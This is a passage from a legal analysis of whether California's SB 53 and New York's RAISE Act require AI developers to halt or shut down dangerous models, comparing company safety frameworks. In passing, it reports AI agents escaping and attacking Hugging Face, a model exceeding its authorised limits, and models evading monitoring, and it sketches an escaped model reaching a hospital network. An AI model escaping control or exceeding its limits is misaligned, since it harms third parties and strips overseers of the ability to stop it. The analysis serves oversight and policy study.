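The compliance clause also gives companies a reason to promise less, as any competent lawyer would point out before publication. A developer that commits to shutting down an escaped model within an hour breaches its framework if the shutdown takes longer, whereas a commitment to "take appropriate action" would be very hard to breach.

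### Which document counts

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two safety documents, one for legal compliance and one for the company's own policy. The act punishes breaches of a developer's "frontier AI framework", so a promise to stop a model is enforceable under this clause only if it is in the compliance document.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework under the act, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

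OpenAI's clearest promise to stop development is in the older document, the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, when a model reaches the framework's top level of danger, "Critical", OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment.

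| Document | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (its SB 53 framework) | Remaining risk above "acceptable" levels | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts | The model "is not deployed", unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough; no express pledge to stop training |
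| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate standards |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (its SB 53 framework) | Risk tiers, but with no binding mitigations attached, according to Gallagher | Anthropic | Vague and discretionary, according to Gallagher |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (voluntary) | No unconditional trigger in its industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic | Some commitments apply only if competitors take the same precautions; Anthropic remains free to pause |
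| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A model lies more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK | xAI, which has treated a coding model as outside the rule | The model cannot be deployed, according to Gallagher |

#### OpenAI's binding text

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that a model "is not deployed" if the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless OpenAI adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. The clause is a self-imposed bar on deployment that California can enforce, even though the present tense makes it look like a description of company practice. OpenAI must comply with its framework, so it cannot easily argue that it was only describing what it does.

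But OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable. It makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", with test results as one input. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that OpenAI had found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, or that it had not seriously made the judgement.

The closest OpenAI's framework comes to promising to halt training or internal use is a sentence saying that a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". It is fair to infer that if the risk is not acceptable, nobody may approve further development and it has to stop, and a state lawyer should make that argument. OpenAI would answer that it never wrote this, and that the framework's introduction says its assessment and mitigation processes cover models it has deployed externally and only "in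 some cases" models it uses internally.

The two OpenAI documents also set different responses to the same capability. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Nolan's description of the Critical level in the voluntary document is nearly word for word the same. Reaching that level leads to a halt in development under the voluntary document, but under the binding one OpenAI reviews the capability when deciding whether to accept the risk.

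The framework is similarly loose on loss of control, which OpenAI defines to include losing the ability to shut a model down. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI attaches no automatic consequence even to this tier, and it calls most of the tiers "exploratory".

The passage on incidents better supports a duty to intervene. OpenAI says that it maintains teams that investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. A court could decide for itself whether containment was necessary. If OpenAI had known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and let them continue, California could have argued with some force that containment was plainly necessary and that OpenAI had breached its framework by not attempting it. In milder cases, it would be hard to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's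 own view of what was necessary.

A lawyer could argue, though weakly, that the state can enforce the stronger promise in the voluntary Preparedness Framework because OpenAI's binding framework incorporates parts of that document. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. But OpenAI also says that it uses the Preparedness Framework where its practices exceed the legal requirements, which suggests that it meant to keep the two separate.

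The rule against misleading statements provides a better basis for a penalty. It covers any materially false or misleading statement about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. A company that published a pledge to halt while privately planning to ignore it would risk a penalty, even if the pledge was in a voluntary policy. But the penalty would be for deceiving the public, so a company that meant its pledge at the time and later changed its mind would probably have made no false statement, and it could keep the model running.

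#### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but a threshold need not lead to a halt. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher's group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the update ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects that it ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

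xAI's rule is unusual because an outsider can check it. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers, and a limit of 50% on a named test leaves little to interpret. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on that test one week after it published the rule. It explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If a company did the same today with a rule in its designated framework, this would be among the easier violations to prove, and it is not obvious that a company advised by cautious lawyers would write such a rule again.

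### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the industry's best-known promise to stop. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a given capability, the company would either put specified safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer committed the company to pausing if it could not meet the safety thresholds.

Anthropic explains its reasons in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that the overall risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped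 design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

Karnofsky's point is a problem for anyone who wants firm duties to halt. A rule that stops development when the company finds a dangerous capability gives the company a reason not to find it. A statutory rule would create the same incentive unless someone other than the company tested for the capability.

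The new policy replaces the pledge with several weaker measures. Anthropic sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It also makes some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. A company can meet that last test with a very dangerous model if it expects the benefits to be great enough.

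Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if its policy does not require a pause. Any company has this freedom. It is worth having, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing, so no one outside the company can require a pause on that basis.

SB 53 did not apply to the change, because the pledge had never been in Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic had welcomed the act two months earlier, saying it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. Anthropic did not abandon this pledge quietly, since it published the new policy and its reasoning and keeps the old versions online. But the episode shows that the act protects only the commitments a company chooses to include in its compliance framework.

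Gallagher thinks the real problem is the use of two documents. She calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the old policy, and argues that if the most safety-conscious developer treats a binding law as a reason to minimise its commitments, the others will follow. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework does assess cyber offence and harmful manipulation, whereas the voluntary policy's thresholds currently cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. For halting a model, though, the range of risks covered matters less than whether the developer has to act when a model crosses a threshold.

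### Changing the promise

A large developer must review its framework every year but may change it at any time, even to weaken or remove a firm commitment. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It needs no one's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

The 30 days for publishing a change to the framework seem to run from the modification. On that reading, a company could delete a promise to halt, release the model the next day and tell the public a month later. The act could also be read to require compliance with the published framework, so that the old promise binds until the company publishes the new text. This second reading fits the act's purpose better, since otherwise nobody could tell from the published document what the company's duties were. A company that relied on the first reading would also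 be leaving a promise on its website that it no longer intended to keep, and might therefore be misleading the public about how it manages risk.

Under either reading, a company that plans ahead can publish the change to its framework and release the model on the same day. But amending the framework cannot undo a breach that has already happened, so doing it the next morning would not help the managers who let the escaped agents run all night.

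OpenAI has bound itself to a slower procedure for changing its Frontier Governance Framework. Its lawyers oversee changes, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight". Since this procedure is part of the framework, OpenAI would breach the framework if it made a material change without going to the committee. But oversight is weaker than approval, and the framework doesn't say that the committee can reject changes.

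Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic put five versions of its voluntary policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the later changes were small, and one gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance, the power to approve outside reviewers. Frequent revision is not a sign of bad faith in a field that moves this fast. But the law treats a revision that corrects a framework the same way as one that weakens it, and relies on embarrassment to discourage companies from weakening theirs.

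### What a breach costs

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

For the leading developers it is far less. Gallagher compares it with Anthropic's reported annualised revenue of nearly $20 billion in the spring of 2026 and with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Both companies have grown since. An unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

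Much therefore depends on how a court would count violations. The act does not specify whether a company that leaves a model running for 30 days in breach of its framework has committed one violation or 30. New York fines companies by the day for a lapsed disclosure statement, so drafters know how to write a daily penalty when they want one, and California's did not write one here. Because the duty is to comply with the framework, a court would more likely count each broken promise than each of several hundred agents, though a bold Attorney General might try to count the agents separately.

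The fine could still matter at the margin, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass it in front of customers, investors and legislators, and might help private plaintiffs. But the fine alone would not give a rational company reason to delay a major release by even a day. The higher caps for repeat violations in New York and Illinois do little to change this.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

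The first public test of the compliance clause came within six weeks of the clause taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, one level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was treating it as "high" as a precaution.

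The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards this classification required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as measures against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The safeguards OpenAI did announce mostly addressed misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* mentions training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to redirect suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

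OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

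The critics were unpersuaded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt about the rule before the release instead of explaining it afterwards. This last complaint seems right whatever the text means, because a company that waits to interpret its own promise until it would have to keep it will rarely find that the promise applies.

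If the Midas Project is correct, OpenAI ignored a bar on deployment, because it should have held the model back until the safeguards were in place. But the legal case has a further gap, because the allegation rests on the Preparedness Framework, which may not have been OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework only in late May, nearly five months after the act took effect. The alleged breach violated the act's compliance clause only if the Preparedness Framework was the one that applied, as the Midas Project assumed. OpenAI's reported defence was about what the text meant, and in Nolan's account the company did not claim that the document lacked legal force. It said only that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

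No outcome is public. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When she returned to the dispute in July, she mentioned no finding or penalty. The lack of a public outcome doesn't indicate whether OpenAI violated the act. The advocacy group ARI predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that without a systematic check on compliance, enforcement has to begin with press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The act does protect whistleblowers who report violations, including a company's breach of its own framework.

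The attack on Hugging Face weakened OpenAI's defence for later models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Nolan in July that agents which had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI would struggle to use the same argument about the models involved in the attack, although the attack does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

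### Who required the pauses of 2026?

Both companies stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026. In most cases they appear to have done so without having made any enforceable promise to stop, so this is only limited evidence that frameworks make companies halt.

In July, several experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. OpenAI did not answer her specific questions about this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the Critical definition supported the experts but saw room for argument, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not qualify.

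OpenAI's first announced pause followed in August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company stopped some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, until it could put stronger security controls in place. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

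This pause is the strongest candidate for one that a framework required. OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In the Preparedness Framework, it pledges to halt "further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary standards. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, which is consistent with the pledge if it had already specified those standards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. OpenAI decided when any requirement to halt began and ended, and it did so under the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary.

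Later in August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. In September, it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents with its agents and said it would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press. In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI does not expressly promise to stop training. A lawyer could connect these pauses to the passage on containing incidents "if necessary", but that passage would hardly require a two-week stop across a whole class of training, so the pauses look like voluntary and sensible decisions.

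The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is different because it concerned a release. OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If OpenAI had concluded that the remaining risk was above acceptable levels, its SB 53 framework forbade the release, and the compliance clause made that rule legally binding. But the reported facts do not show whether this was the reason, because a model can exceed its instructions without posing a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a company might well decline to sell such a model for ordinary commercial reasons.

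Anthropic's pauses had even less to do with a framework. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had dropped its general pledge to pause, and if Gallagher's description of its compliance framework is right, no binding rule replaced it. In pausing, Anthropic used the freedom it had taken care to preserve in April.

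The companies stopped without a legal command and at some expense, which could reassure someone who favours light regulation. OpenAI said that its stronger security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had broken into another company, and in each case the company chose what to stop and for how long. A rival with a vague enough framework could have continued without breaking any promise SB 53 would enforce.

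OpenAI has asked California to add a monitoring duty to the act, and it also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller developers, who would find them harder to afford. He thought the protections might still be necessary. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the request, OpenAI does not ask for a duty to stop a model when the monitoring finds something wrong.

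## Shutdown and deployment clauses that were drafted and then removed

The California and New York legislatures both passed bills with shutdown or deployment clauses that the current laws lack. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Governor Hochul signed New York's, the original RAISE Act, in December 2025 and replaced it three months later. A lawyer could argue from this history that the clauses were left out of the current laws deliberately, so no court should read a duty to halt into them. The argument is strong in New York but weaker in California, where the enacted text is better evidence than the history.

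### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

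Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". It also had to write a safety protocol detailing when it would use that capability, and make sure its staff followed the protocol as written. The protocol's requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check. Operators of large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources running a customer's models if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

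Even SB 1047 didn't directly order a developer to shut a model down when a particular event occurred. It required the developer to set its own shutdown conditions and state them in objective detail. SB 53 also lets the developer choose the conditions, but the developer's framework can leave them out or say only "We will shut down a model when management considers it appropriate," which would hardly have met SB 1047's requirement.

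The bill's bar on use and release came closest to a duty to halt. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes; or something comparably grave. The developer also could not use such a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that discovered such a risk in a model already writing its software would have had to stop using the model for that work.

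Under the bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction over any violation, and the injunction could have served as a stop order. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if that computing power cost over $100 million, so 10% would have been more than $10 million for those models.

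These clauses would have partly changed the position of the hypothetical company whose agents escaped to a rented server. The company would have needed a working shutdown switch before it started training the successor model, and its managers would have had to follow whatever shutdown conditions they had written down. The ban on use would have been harder to apply, because the agents were in a test and the bill exempted reasonable evaluation. However, leaving runaway agents on someone else's server until morning hardly seems reasonable.

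The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the "full shutdown" requirement as covering models that companies "directly control". This limit spared developers from having to recall weights they had published. Read literally, it also excluded a copy that had escaped its developer's control, which is the copy one would most want to shut down. A court might have avoided this result by reading "controlled" in the definition to mean legal control.

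### New York's bar on deployment and its repeal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that the legislature passed in June 2025, forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction. This version did not require developers to have a shutdown capability or to state shutdown conditions.

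The original act defined "deploy" more broadly than the amended act does. Its definition included the developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that ran a dangerous model on its own commercial projects would have broken the deployment rule even without selling access to anyone. The amended act counts only access by third parties as deployment, so restoring the old rule alone would not bring back the limit on internal use.

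A chapter amendment removed the bar. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that in this procedure the governor signs a bill in return for agreed changes, which legislative leaders then introduce separately. No law requires the legislature to honor the agreement, but it always has. Hochul has used the procedure more than any of her predecessors, for roughly one bill in seven.

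Senator Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly followed on 11 March. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repeals and replaces the entire article that the original act created.

The whole article was removed at once, so nobody had to vote separately on the bar on deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the legislature kept several of its own provisions, so the bar's removal was not an accident of copying from California. The 72-hour reporting deadline and its test of "reasonable belief" were two subdivisions below the bar in the original act, and they survived. Nearly the same wording had appeared in SB 1047, which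 Newsom vetoed in California.

On a literal reading, New York's bar on deploying unreasonably dangerous models may have been in force for eight days. The original act was to take effect on the 90th day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026, but she did not sign the amendment postponing the act to 1 January 2027 until 27 March. This has little practical importance, because both houses had already passed the replacement by then, and it does not affect what the current act means.

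The table compares the clauses in the earlier texts with the current law.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Conditions for a shutdown | Developer must state them in detail | Developer may leave them out | None | Developer may leave them out |
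| Unreasonably dangerous model | No release, and no internal use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance | Developer must describe how it reviews risks before deployment or extensive internal use | No deployment, which includes most internal use | Same as SB 53 |
| Care | Duty to take reasonable care | Finding that safety depends partly on "due care" | Duty to implement appropriate safeguards before deployment | Finding similar to SB 53's |
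| Injunction for the Attorney General | Yes | None in the act | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for harmful or imminently dangerous violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The reasons given at the time

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope and the evidence behind it. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. None of these objections is an argument against being able to switch a model off. Newsom agreed that California should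 not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He returned to the subject of shutdown rules in 2026.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". That is also a fair summary of SB 53. If he is right, much of SB 1047 survived in SB 53. The parts dropped include the shutdown capability, the bar on use and release, and the injunction.

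After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report argued that policymakers need to know what risks developers have found and what they are doing about them, because the companies hold most of this information. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, presents the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Arguing for transparency first does not rule out stricter rules later. The analysis quotes the group as writing that oversight is "critical" for internal testing and safety controls as well as for external outputs.

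State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. He also says that SB 53 sets "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk", so he evidently expects disclosure to have some effect on conduct. A court would give little weight to one legislator's description, even the author's, but his description fits the text of the bills.

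In New York, Hochul's approval memorandum described a framework she had negotiated with the legislature. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* based its advice to companies on that framework and the new bills rather than on the act she had just signed. It predicted that the amendments would bring New York's rules largely into line with California's. California had no bar on deployment, so consistency between the states is a plausible reason for dropping New York's, and it doesn't imply that the bar was unworkable.

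### How much the omissions prove

A developer's lawyer would argue that legislators in both states knew how to forbid the use of a dangerous model, because they had written a rule like that before, and chose to enact laws without one. On this argument, a court should not add such a rule.

This argument is very strong in New York. The legislature enacted a bar on deployment and then repealed it, and a repeal is a law, which has more authority than a committee report or an abandoned draft. A judge who found an implied bar in the new act would be restoring one that the legislature had deliberately removed.

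California's Legislature passed SB 1047 with its shutdown clauses and its bar on use and release intact, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 was a new bill the following year. American courts are generally cautious about inferring what a statute means from a different bill that failed, since bills fail for many reasons. Legislators may have left the shutdown clauses out of SB 53 because they feared another veto. Even if most of them still wanted a shutdown rule, the text they passed and the governor signed has none, and a court cannot enforce a rule that was never enacted.

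SB 53's own history is better evidence. In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee told members that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures and requires them only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The act goes slightly further than "whether" suggests, because it requires developers to have protocols for reducing those risks and to follow them. Still, nobody who relied on the analysis would have thought they were voting for a duty to halt a model.

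The committee also listed the changes made to overcome opposition, including removing the independent audit, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". The list does not include the removal of the shutdown clause, which suggests that the clause was not removed in late bargaining. The narrower incident categories also matter for the hypothetical model that escapes into a hospital network before hurting anyone. A court that wanted to treat the escape as a reportable loss of control would have to explain why the Legislature had just narrowed the definition.

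The most persuasive evidence is in the text of SB 53 and doesn't depend on SB 1047. SB 53 lists the violations for which a large developer can be penalized, which are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Leaving a dangerous model running is not on the list. The act also lets a court grant an injunction to an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The drafters therefore knew how to provide for urgent court orders, but they didn't provide for one to stop a model.

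The omissions are a good reason not to find an unwritten shutdown duty in the acts. A company that promises in its own framework to halt a model is still bound by that promise, because both acts expressly require compliance with the framework. The omissions also do not show that courts lack power to stop a model under some other law. AGORA's copy of SB 53 provides that the act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's amended act has the same provision.

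### The finding on "due care"

The best textual argument for an implied duty relies on the last of SB 53's general findings. The Legislature declared that the act is meant to increase transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part" on whether developers take due care, in proportion to the foreseeable risks, when they build and deploy their models. One could argue that a developer that keeps running a model it knows to be out of control is not taking due care, and that the Legislature must have meant to forbid this. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

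Courts can use a finding to choose between two plausible readings of a provision that imposes duties, but they do not normally treat the finding itself as imposing a duty. One reason is fairness, because a company facing a penalty should be able to find the rule it broke in the provisions that impose duties. SB 53's finding also lacks the "shall" that the act uses to impose duties. It is a prediction that safety "will depend" on care, and the word "but" suggests that the Legislature thought the act's transparency rules would not themselves secure that care.

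SB 1047 would have given developers a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It listed four considerations for judging whether they had done so, including the quality of their safety protocol and how faithfully they had followed it. An earlier version set a stricter standard, "reasonable assurance", which the drafters replaced with reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that opponents probably helped to remove the stricter standard by wrongly describing it as a demand for proof of safety, although the bill stated that it did not mean full or practical certainty. After the bill was vetoed, the only general reference to care was in a legislative finding.

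The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally doesn't change this much. It should help when the meaning of an existing duty is in doubt, such as whether a vague framework is a "compliant document" or when a company has "discovered" an incident. In those cases a broad reading would give the public and officials more information, which is the purpose the Legislature stated most clearly. The law's ultimate purpose is to prevent catastrophes, since the findings mention loss of control and the need for government to respond effectively, but almost every safety law has a purpose of this kind. If that were enough to create a duty to halt a model, it would also be enough to create the audit requirement that the Legislature had just cut from the bill.

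The argument is even weaker in New York. The amended RAISE Act has a nearly identical finding, with "and" in place of "but", but it contains no instruction to construe the act liberally. The state legislature had also just repealed the clause that a liberal reading would restore.

The finding may be more useful in a negligence suit than under the two acts. "Due care" is a term from negligence law, which already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. A plaintiff suing over harm caused by an escaped model could cite the finding as evidence that the state regarded such care as necessary and the risks as foreseeable. The duty, and any power to order the developer to stop, would then come from negligence law.

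## Who can order a stop under existing law

Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act lets an official order a developer to stop a model. A court may be able to do so under older, more general laws. Both acts leave those laws in force, and California is relying on such laws in its lawsuit against OpenAI. These laws work better against a company that tests models carelessly for months than against a model's sudden escape, because someone has to learn of the danger, bring a case and persuade a judge before the company must do anything.

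### Remedies inside the acts

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, and the enforcement section in AGORA's copy of the act provides no other remedy. A company that broke its own framework by leaving a model running could therefore lose the case, pay the penalty, and keep running the model, though it would risk a second suit.

The act's one injunction clause protects whistleblowers. To get an injunction, an employee punished for reporting a danger needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. If the engineer who noticed the escaped agents were fired for telling the Attorney General, a judge could order the company to rehire her but could not use this clause to make it stop the agents.

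New York's Attorney General can also sue for civil penalties under the state's RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act expressly creates no private right of action, so a victim of an escaped model cannot sue under it. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose penalties only related to the disclosure statement. It must give notice and hold a hearing before it charges the $1,000 a day, which would total $365,000 for a company that ignored the rule for a year.

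The disclosure rule could still lead to a stop order, because a large developer that operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement is breaking the law. Under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a much older statute, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. She could plausibly use it against a company that kept operating a model without filing a statement. The company could then have the order lifted by filing the statement, no matter how dangerous its model was.

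#### Could New York's office write a duty to halt?

The new office's power to make rules includes "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". Those words let the office pursue safety through reports and publications, not by ordering that a model be switched off, though a supporter of a halt rule would stress the word "safety" and the office's general authority to carry out the statute.

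New York's courts have been strict about agencies setting policy that the legislature has not. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the issue. The court used the same reasoning in 2014 to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. An agency rule against running dangerous models would be harder to defend than either, because the legislature passed a ban on deployment and then repealed it.

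A more modest rule might survive a court challenge. The office could require each framework to state the conditions under which the developer would stop a model and who decides whether those conditions have been met. This would formally be a publication requirement, but the act also obliges large developers to comply with their frameworks, so any firm condition a company published would become binding. A company could avoid committing itself, however, by publishing "when senior management considers it appropriate", or even "none". If the office dictated a minimum condition, it would itself be creating a duty to halt, and a court would probably strike the rule down.

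### What the acts leave in place

SB 53 has a clause that preserves other laws. Without it, a developer might argue that the Legislature settled the whole subject by choosing transparency for frontier models, and that a court should not use a general statute to forbid what SB 53 allows.

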